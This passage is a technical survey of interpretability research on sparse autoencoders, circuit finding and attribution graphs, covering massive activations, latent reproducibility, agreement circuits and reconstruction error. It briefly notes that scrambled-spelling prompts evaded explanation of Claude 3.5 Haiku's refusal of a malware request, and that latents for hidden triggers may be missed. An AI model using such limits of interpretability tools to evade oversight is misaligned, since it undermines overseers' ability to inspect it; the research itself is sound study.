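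One such token can dominate the activations of a whole passage. Let $M$ be the squared length of its activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove that a single direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length. If one activation in a passage of 128 tokens is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least $10{,}000/10{,}127$, or 98.7%. The bound doesn't apply directly to variance, which is measured from the mean rather than from zero, but Delisle and Tan found 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component, in the middle layers of ten models.

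### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Let $v$ be this dominant direction, with length one, and suppose an activation is simply $a\,v$, with $a$ positive. A single latent pointing along $v$ can rebuild it perfectly. So can two latents that lean away from $v$ on opposite sides:

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

Here $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If each latent has an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the sideways parts cancel:

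$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_1 + d_2) = a\,v$$

There are infinitely many choices of $u$. If a second run uses a direction $u'$ perpendicular to $u$, the cosine similarity between its latents and those of the first run is $\cos^2\theta$, which is below 0.7 whenever $\theta$ exceeds about 33°. Both dictionaries are then perfect, but none of their latents match. Training a TopK autoencoder does not favor one solution over another, because TopK limits how many latents are active, not how strongly they fire. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries each used 38 to 106 latents for this purpose, about 1% of those alive. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly towards the dominant direction.

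Ablating one of these latents breaks the cancellation. At $\theta = 60°$ each of the two has an activation of $a$, and removing the first leaves

$$a\,d_2 = 0.5\,a\,v - 0.87\,a\,u$$

Removing one latent removes half of the dominant signal and leaves a sideways component of $0.87a$ that was never in the model's activation. Since $a$ can be in the thousands, this component can be much larger than whatever the model represents along $u$. The squared error is $a^2$, the same as if both latents were removed, although removing both would leave no sideways error. A large ablation effect here shows that another latent was cancelling this one's sideways component, and is little evidence of what the model computes.

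Real dictionaries show signs of such cancellation. In GPT-2, the separate effects of ablating the top 50 latents add up to 4.8 nats, but removing a group of 455 that includes nearly all of them has an effect of only 2.4 nats. Delisle and Tan also removed only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction, which reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models. This test is less informative because the figure is also high, about 106%, in the Gemma models, whose top latents do recur. An ordinary latent lies mostly outside the dominant direction anyway. The proof that many solutions are equally good is also limited, since it covers only an isolated signal. None of 40 attempts to retrain this group of latents from new random starts, with the rest of the dictionary fixed, came within 1% of the original reconstruction error.

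### The most important latents recur least

Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents per token, usually with five seeds per model. They ranked latents by how much zero-ablating each one changed the loss. They counted a latent as recurring if another run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

| Model | Variance on the dominant direction | All latents that recur | Top 50 that recur |
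|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62% | 4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49% | 13% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% |

In the five most affected models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents have no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. In the two Gemma models, the top latents have a match more often than random ones do. The excess of unmatched latents is confined to the very top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's top 300 latents, 60% have a match, a higher share than in the dictionary as a whole.

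This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents carry most of the signal, since random groups of latents contain few of the problematic 1%. Their GPT-2 dictionaries also explained only 89% of the variance, while Delisle and Tan's explained 99.6%. This suggests that massive activations had little effect on Gerasimov and colleagues' data.

How many top-ranked features recur after retraining depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with another of its own nonzero values, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Leaving the first token out of the ranking raised GPT-2's figure from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining. Ranking by attribution lowered the Gemma figures to 45.5% and 16%. Similar decoder directions are also only a proxy for similar function. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across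 Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output.

### What the variance explained leaves out

The dominant direction also distorts the usual score for a dictionary. The reconstruction error splits into a part along the direction and a part at right angles to it. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance,

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

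Dictionaries rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037, so the dictionary explains 99.96% of the variance. However, it leaves 33% of the variance outside one direction unexplained (0.00037 divided by $1 - w$, or 0.00112), and nearly everything that depends on the text lies outside that direction. In GPT-2, the same calculation raises the unexplained share from 0.4% to 14%. Figures for variance explained are therefore not comparable between models unless $w$ is known.

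Many public dictionaries avoid most of the problem through preprocessing. In OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which rescale every token's activation to the same length, the corrected FVU is only 1.03 times the reported one. But in Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection from Google, the typical ratio is 2.1.

Massive activations may also inflate the share of loss recovered. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing only the dominant component with its mean raises the loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats, so much of this share can come from reconstructing something close to a constant.

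### Corrections

Delisle and Tan's main correction subtracts the dominant component from each activation, trains the dictionary on what remains, and adds the component back before the model continues. In the models whose top latents had recurred unusually rarely, the correction raised the share of the top 50 that recur to between 73% and 99.5%. It also freed latents to represent the rest of the activation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% and the damage to the model's predictions by 44%. The other models improved less, with the error falling by 1% to 5%.

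A penalty on the total activation of the latents also works, because the two leaning latents need a combined activation of $a/\cos\theta$, which at 60° is twice what a single aligned latent needs. Adding the penalty to GPT-2's dictionaries raised the share of the top 50 latents that recur after retraining from 6% to 95%, and changed the number of active latents and the error by less than 1%. However, 73% of the top 50 still leaned towards the dominant direction, so latents that recur do not necessarily represent features of the text.

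For an existing dictionary, researchers can leave such latents out of the ranking. This excludes 0.7% to 4% of the latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. The new list is also more useful for editing the model's behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents. In Pythia-1.4B, this worked in 32% of sentences with five latents from the new top 50 and in none with five from the original top 50.

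The correction also makes importance look much less concentrated. The average effect of ablating one of the top 50 latents falls from 0.097 to 0.013 nats in GPT-2 and from 0.054 to 0.006 in Pythia-1.4B. Most of the top latents' apparent importance in these two models came from broken cancellation. In Gemma-2-2B the average falls by a little under half.

### Which measurements of concentration hold up

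Rankings are least trustworthy when they come from zero ablation in the middle layers of strongly affected models, the dictionary limits only the number of active latents, and the text includes the first token. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on the total strength of their latents, as the Claude dictionaries were, are probably safer. When Delisle and Tan tested dictionaries of this type, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents recurred in each model.

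In their width sweep on Gemma-2-2B, Sarkar and Deka ranked latents by attribution, the kind of measure under which fewer than half of that model's top 50 recurred. But without the start token, which evaluations of Gemma Scope normally exclude, the dominant direction holds only about 20% of the variance at layer 12. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) also found that a single pair of opposite latents reconstructs most of this direction in Gemma Scope, whatever the dictionary's width. The counts of causally active latents are therefore probably not an artefact of massive activations. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, so it is unknown whether the same latents would rank highest with a different seed.

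Measurements on a specific task should be less affected by this problem if they replace a latent's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt. A massive activation is nearly the same on both prompts, so it mostly cancels out. The grammar circuit that Marks and colleagues found has a further advantage because it comes from Pythia-70M, where the top latents recur after retraining as often as the rest. Distributions of firing rates should also change little, since the problematic latents are only about 1% of the dictionary.

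None of the corrections makes the dictionary as a whole much more reproducible. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44% to 68% of all latents recur. Since unstable latents tend to fire less often, a latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour could appear in one run and be missing from the next.

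## Explaining one behaviour at a time: subject–verb agreement and attribution graphs

A ranking over general text can miss nearly all the latents behind a particular skill, as it did in the recall test on verb agreement. Many researchers therefore start from one behaviour. They collect prompts that trigger it and look for the components that produce it on those prompts, often along with the connections between them, and call the result a circuit. Circuits are often small, which supports the concentration hypothesis, but each covers only the behaviour it came from.

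### Scoring nodes on paired sentences

Marks and colleagues looked for the circuits that Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B use to match verbs to subjects. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The task gets harder when other words come between the noun and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb should be "have". The sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers".

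Each node in a circuit is usually one latent at one token position. The latents come from dictionaries at three points in every layer: the output of attention, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and the running total that both outputs are added to. Pythia-70M has about 620,000 latents for each token, including those from another dictionary for its input. Reconstruction errors are also nodes, one for each dictionary at each position.

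To score a node, let $m$ be the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verb forms. The node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the model reads a sentence $x$ but the node takes the value it has on the partner sentence:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a = a_{\text{partner}}) - m(x)$$

Marks and colleagues estimate this effect from gradients, average it over many pairs, and keep every node whose average effect, positive or negative, is larger than a threshold. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit. A latent with the same value on both sentences scores zero, so the circuit covers how the model detects a plural subject but not how it predicts that a verb comes next.

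Two scores measure the quality of a circuit $C$. For faithfulness, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average value over the dataset and check how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average when every node is set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. A score of 0.5 means half of the preference remains, which may still be enough to pick the right verb.

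Completeness is the same score for the rest of the model, with the circuit ablated. The best value is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can do the task alone.

### How small the agreement circuit is

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that explain most of the behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in a circuit small enough to read by hand | 86 | 223 |
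| Faithfulness of the hand-read circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed performance on the task, even with all the error nodes left in place. Doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The counts leave out part of the mechanism. Marks and colleagues ignored the first third of each circuit when they measured faithfulness, because the early layers mostly process particular words and the test sentences use different words from the sentences that produced the circuit. A circuit for agreement in general would also need whatever the model uses to recognise each of the many English nouns as singular or plural.

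Error nodes also make the circuits look smaller than they are. Each counts as one node but is an uninterpreted vector, with 512 entries in Pythia-70M. Removing all the error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. Most of the damage came from removing the errors in the residual stream (the model's running total), and removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

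The circuits interpreted by hand are for sentences with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which probably need more nodes than simpler sentences. Both models use two mechanisms. Some latents detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs everywhere. Others detect where the relative clause ends and carry the subject's number to that point. Gemma also has latents that track the number of a noun phrase until the phrase ends. This account is sensible, but the circuits behind it recover only about a fifth of the behaviour.

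Reading a whole circuit can still be useful. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They read all 67 latents in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while agreement between the classifier's answers and the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This did not require anyone to identify gender as the problem in advance. However, the gender latents were bound to appear in the circuit because gender affected the classifier on ordinary biographies, whereas latents for a trigger that no biography contained would not have appeared.

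### The same task with neurons

The large advantage of latents over neurons depended partly on what counted as a neuron. An MLP expands its input into a long list of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and mixes the results into a shorter vector. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of that shorter vector as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the neurons before the mixing step, which made circuits for the same agreement task about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B.

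A better attribution method closed most of the remaining gap. It computes gradients using linear approximations of the model's nonlinear operations, although the final tests still use the original model. With this method, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. Sparse autoencoders therefore do not create the concentration of this behaviour. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so their circuits need no error nodes.

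The 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism, because attention runs as usual in this test. Importance is also much less concentrated in connections than in neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections among them to recover 80% of the behaviour. A short list of neurons may also be harder to explain than a short list of latents, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

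They also traced how Llama finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and they picked by hand 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions. Changing the activation of just one of these had a surprisingly large effect, as it could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. Still, they say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

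### Cross-layer transcoders

According to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, the method of Marks and colleagues needs three dictionaries for every layer, which together usually have more parameters than the model itself. The method also needs a set of similar prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which uses one large dictionary for the whole model and explains a single output on a single prompt.

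Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its latents can take over the MLP's work. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the input at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output, then

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

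JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the total prediction error plus a penalty on active latents.

Latents that contribute to several layers reduce duplication. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that with a separate transcoder for each layer, information that persists through the model needs a new latent in every layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read but may be less accurate. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another from layer to layer, and if the model does work that way, the shorter circuit leaves that out.

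Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had an average of 88 active latents per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 and an error of about 21.7%.

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP replaced by the transcoder's predictions. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so the replacement model can fail even when each layer's prediction is decent.

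### Attribution graphs

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the replacement model's error back at each layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. Because this procedure guarantees the match, the match is not evidence that the latents explain the output.

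An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from latent $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. With attention and normalisation fixed, the edges into a latent add up to its total input. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, so any path traced back to one stops there.

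Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges so that those entering any node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning an attribution graph means keeping the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then keeping the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

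The effect of stricter or looser pruning is visible in a graph for an acronym prompt:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

For attribution graphs, completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes, weighted by each node's influence. Higher is better, and the measure differs from the completeness used for the agreement circuits. The first 27 nodes reach 0.58, and the last 99 add 0.04. A single prompt thus has a few dominant nodes and a long tail, much like importance on general text.

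The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error node. In one example, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two kinds of transcoder differ much more on replacement because losses multiply along a path. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains traceable after two steps and 41% after four. In another example, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

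These scores, unlike faithfulness, do not measure a share of the model's behaviour. The influence calculation uses absolute values, so an input that promotes the answer and one that suppresses it both count as positive.

### How often the graphs explain a prompt

Experiments on the original model partly support the graphs. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graph and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but became less similar over further layers. The researchers often had to set latents to negative values rather than to zero to change the output noticeably, probably because the latents capture only part of the mechanism.

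Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that it gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is informal, and they chose the prompts themselves. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

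Attribution graphs sometimes fail because they hold attention patterns fixed. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer "B" to a latent for text that follows "(b)". It does not show how the model chose 1945, because that choice is made through the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three latents that fire on the correct option and play a crucial role, but they could only guess how these affect attention.

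Errors can also hide the cause of behaviour that matters for safety. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling and capitals, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why, because nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They attribute this to the prompt being unlike the transcoder's training text. Attackers often use unusual text on purpose, so graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

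### Adding 36 and 59

Even a readable graph can describe only a small part of a skill. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows several calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum, using latents for totals near 92. Another works out the last digit, using latents that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Their results combine to give 95.

The latents for 6 plus 9 act like one cell of an addition table. The model needs such narrow latents because a single latent cannot recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Its input is a sum of one term for each number, $p(a) + q(b)$, and it fires when this is positive. Suppose it fires for $1+4$ and $2+3$, as a latent for "the sum is 5" should. The following always holds:

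$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the latent also wrongly fires for $1+3$ or $2+4$. The model therefore needs an intermediate step in which narrow latents detect particular combinations. A latent for "ends in 5" can then draw on the latents for 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8.

Interventions supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last column, and the tens digit stayed the same. The same logic predicts 92 when the final 9 is suppressed, but Haiku answered 91, so the account is incomplete.

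An addition table for last digits has 100 cells, and each problem uses only one, so the graph for 36 plus 59 does not show how the model adds 7 and 8. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 latents are prominent in at least one of the 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. This total can support either hypothesis. It is far larger than the number of nodes in a typical pruned graph, but it is smaller than the number of problems, so the model must reuse latents heavily.

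Addition also shows how easily researchers can mislabel latents. Ameisen and colleagues looked at examples in ordinary text and concluded that a latent meant "the sum ends in 5", when it was actually for 6 plus 9. They found the mistake because they could check every addition problem. Nobody can list every request that a model should refuse, so a similar mistake about a refusal latent could go unnoticed.

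### Backup paths

A circuit can also be too small because it leaves out components that could take over from one another. Suppose $B$ is fully active if either $A_1$ or $A_2$ is active:

$$B = \min(1,\; A_1 + A_2)$$

When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to zero leaves $B$ at 1. Ablating them one at a time therefore makes neither look important, although ablating both would switch $B$ off. Averaging the gradient between a node's original value and its replacement doesn't help, because $B$ stays at 1 as the node's value changes.

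In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an OR gate. They contrast it with an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately. Most methods, including the scoring of the agreement circuits, start from a normal run and corrupt one component at a time, which identifies AND gates but misses OR gates. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one component at a time identifies OR gates, because restoring either input is enough to switch one on, but it misses AND gates. They propose combining the two tests, which identifies all three types.

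With these gates, a circuit can also score well while missing parts of the mechanism. It needs only one input of each OR gate to be perfectly faithful. For a perfect completeness score in the agreement test, it needs only one input of each AND gate, because removing that input disables the gate. Ablating a few nodes destroys performance on agreement, but the full mechanism could still be much larger.

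Chen and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small, using tasks such as identifying who received a drink. At the same circuit size, combining the tests made circuits more complete but left their faithfulness about the same, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have exposed the missing parts. The circuits also depended less on the random seed. Inputs to the same OR gate nearly always came from components with the same function, as expected of backups. Removing a single OR connection had little effect on the output, but this result is partly circular because the method identified OR connections as those the usual test had missed. The study looked at whole attention heads and MLPs, so it is unclear how common such backups are among latents.

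The edges in an attribution graph measure contributions to a latent's total input, so two active inputs to an OR gate both appear, although the graph doesn't show that either would be enough. The graph omits backups that become active only after an ablation, and latents that matter because they have been suppressed. For example, some latents make Haiku decline to answer, and these are suppressed when the prompt contains a familiar name. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find them.

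Searching directly for small circuits that perform well can also produce a circuit that works even though the full model never used it. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post about models trained to have few nonzero weights, cites earlier work in which choosing the right parts of a network with random weights gave good performance on vision tasks. The agreement circuits are less exposed to this risk because their method scores each node by its effect in the full model and doesn't search for a combination that performs well.

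### From one circuit to the whole model

Explaining a whole model through circuits means explaining every latent that appears in any of them. The total depends on how much the circuits share. Suppose every circuit draws on a common core of $c$ latents and adds $u$ latents of its own. For $n$ behaviours, the total is

$$c + n\,u$$

With a core of 10,000 latents and 20,000 behaviours, the total is 30,000 latents if each behaviour adds one and about two million if each adds 100. Circuits of about a hundred nodes are consistent with either total.

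The evidence on whether latents are shared across contexts is mixed. Marks and colleagues found that the circuit for agreement across a relative clause overlaps substantially with the one for agreement across a phrase like "near the cars". It overlaps less with the circuit for simple sentences, although the grammatical rule is the same. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, so producing even one common word uses different latents in different contexts.

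Counting behaviours is difficult too. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped contexts in which Pythia-70M seemed to make the same kind of prediction, and traced circuits for thousands of groups. In one group, the model continued sequences, for example by predicting "4" after a second "A" when "A3" had appeared earlier. The circuit for this seemingly single skill combined latents for counting up in general with latents for specific patterns such as "A3 … A". A second group, in which the model predicted the word "to", also involved two mechanisms.

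A collection of this kind could help determine how many latents are needed in total. Researchers could add circuits one by one and count the new latents in each. If that count falls towards zero, a modest set of latents covers the behaviours in the collection. If it levels off above zero, the total keeps growing with the number of behaviours. The result would still depend on the text used to find the behaviours.

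## What the dictionary leaves out: the reconstruction error

Removing the error nodes badly damaged the agreement circuits, so what a dictionary fails to reconstruct matters even for an ordinary skill. The makeup of this error is directly relevant to the tail hypothesis. If the error is a sum of features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, wider dictionaries should gradually turn it into latents that researchers can study. Otherwise, much of the error will remain even with wider dictionaries.

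### A floor under the error

An early sign that width might not be enough came from Gao and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the unexplained variance. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, it is

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Only the first term depends on the width. With 128 active latents the second term is 0.18, so the formula predicts that at least 18% of the variance will stay unexplained however wide the dictionary is. At 16 million latents the total is 23%, and halving the difference of about 5 percentage points would take a dictionary about 23 times as wide.

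Gao and colleagues were at first unsure whether the reconstruction error should have a floor, but adding one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure other than sparse features. The floor applies to dictionaries that people can realistically train. They point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation with a single latent, but its latents would have no structure worth studying.

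A few active latents cannot capture much of a signal that is spread evenly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if a dictionary's latents are all at right angles and a fixed number are active, the share they capture goes to zero as the number of directions grows. For example, the 64 largest of 2,304 independent Gaussian values, ranked by absolute size, account for only about 18% of the sum of squares. The proof does not cover dictionaries with more latents than dimensions, which can do somewhat better. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries with 64 active latents per token that reconstructed activations better than 64 principal components did, but still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the cause of the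 floor in reconstruction error as unresolved.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from the Pile. They left out the first 200 tokens of every passage because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily.

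Write the error as $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$. For each dictionary, Engels and colleagues used 150,000 of the activations to find the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$B = \arg\min_{B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|Bx - e(x)\|^2$$

They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e(x) - Bx$, the nonlinear error. Adding the linear error back to the reconstruction gives a new measure of what is left:

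$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variance of $x$ that the sum $\hat{x} + Bx$ explains. If a dictionary has an ordinary FVU of 0.30 and a nonlinear FVU of 0.15, the linear map $B$ accounts for half of its error.

The regression is informative because the error from a missing feature can be a linear function of $x$. Suppose a dictionary lacks a latent for a feature whose direction is the unit vector $y$, at right angles to every other feature. The error is then $(x \cdot y)\,y$, which equals $Bx$ for the matrix $B = yy^T$, so a linear map predicts it exactly. The encoder's mistakes in choosing which latents should fire are harder to predict this way, because the choice depends on thresholds.

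Linear regression predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. A separate regression predicted only the squared length of the error, which measures how badly the dictionary does on each token. Engels and colleagues report a success rate of over 90% for this second regression in their summary and 70% to 95% in their detailed results. The rate was lower in the first and last few layers.

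Shrinkage does not fully explain the error. The dictionaries' reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5. If shrinkage were the only cause, the error would point along the activation and the similarity would be close to 1.

Width and the number of active latents affected the results differently:

| | Wider dictionary | More active latents |
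|---|---|---|
| Share of the error vector that is linear | falls | falls |
| Predictability of the error's length | falls | mostly rises |
| Nonlinear FVU in the middle layers | roughly constant | falls |

### Missing features or something else

To interpret these results, Engels and colleagues assume that a dictionary with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features, as Michaud and colleagues' argument also predicts. The error then has three sources:

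$$e(x) = \sum_{i>m} w_i\,y_i \;+\; D(x) \;+\; I(x)$$

The sum contains the missing features, each with a strength $w_i$ and a direction $y_i$. $D(x)$ is a dense part of the activation that no sparse dictionary can represent. $I(x)$ is the error the autoencoder introduces on the features it has learned, for example by giving one the wrong strength. A tail of undiscovered features would appear in the sum, which is the only term that has to shrink as $m$ grows.

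The linear error shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, which suggests that some of it comes from missing features. But when Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total error and extended it to very wide dictionaries, the curve levelled off above the nonlinear error. So some linear error would probably remain at any width, presumably from the dense part.

Missing features could also explain why the length of the error is predictable. Suppose each missing feature is either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$, and all directions are at right angles. Let $a = \sum_i s_i\,y_i$, summed over the missing features. Then $a \cdot x$ is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the missing features that are present, which equals the squared length of the error. The length of the nonlinear error was less predictable than that of the linear error, as expected if the nonlinear error contained fewer missing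 features.

Comparing small and large dictionaries suggests that the error doesn't come only from a tail of rare features the dictionary hasn't learned. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a large dictionary's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a small dictionary's error by a single constant, so large dictionaries have large errors in mostly the same contexts as small ones. If widening a dictionary only added missing features, the error should fall sharply on tokens with those features and stay the same elsewhere. Still, a tail could produce this pattern if some tokens involve many more rare features than others, because even a large dictionary would capture only some of them.

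In the middle layers, the nonlinear error hardly changed with dictionary width, either on average or on the individual tokens that Engels and colleagues plotted. This is the strongest sign that the reconstruction error includes something other than a tail. The nonlinear error fell somewhat in other layers, though few dictionaries were available there. If the middle-layer trend continues, widening a dictionary while keeping the same number of active latents will never remove this error.

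### How far the split can be trusted

Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on data with known sources of error. They used a dictionary's own reconstructions as the activations, removed some latents to imitate missing features, and added noise to imitate $D$ and $I$. Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for $D$ and 0.90 for $I$.

In a second test, Engels and colleagues built noiseless activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, then removed some of the directions. The nonlinear error should have stayed constant, but it rose and then fell as they removed more. A linear map can isolate missing features only if they lie in a part of the space that the learned features do not occupy, and heavy superposition leaves little such space. Some of the error that the regression classifies as nonlinear could therefore come from missing features. Engels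 and colleagues consider random directions a poor imitation of real activations, and the roughly constant nonlinear error in real models gives this view some support.

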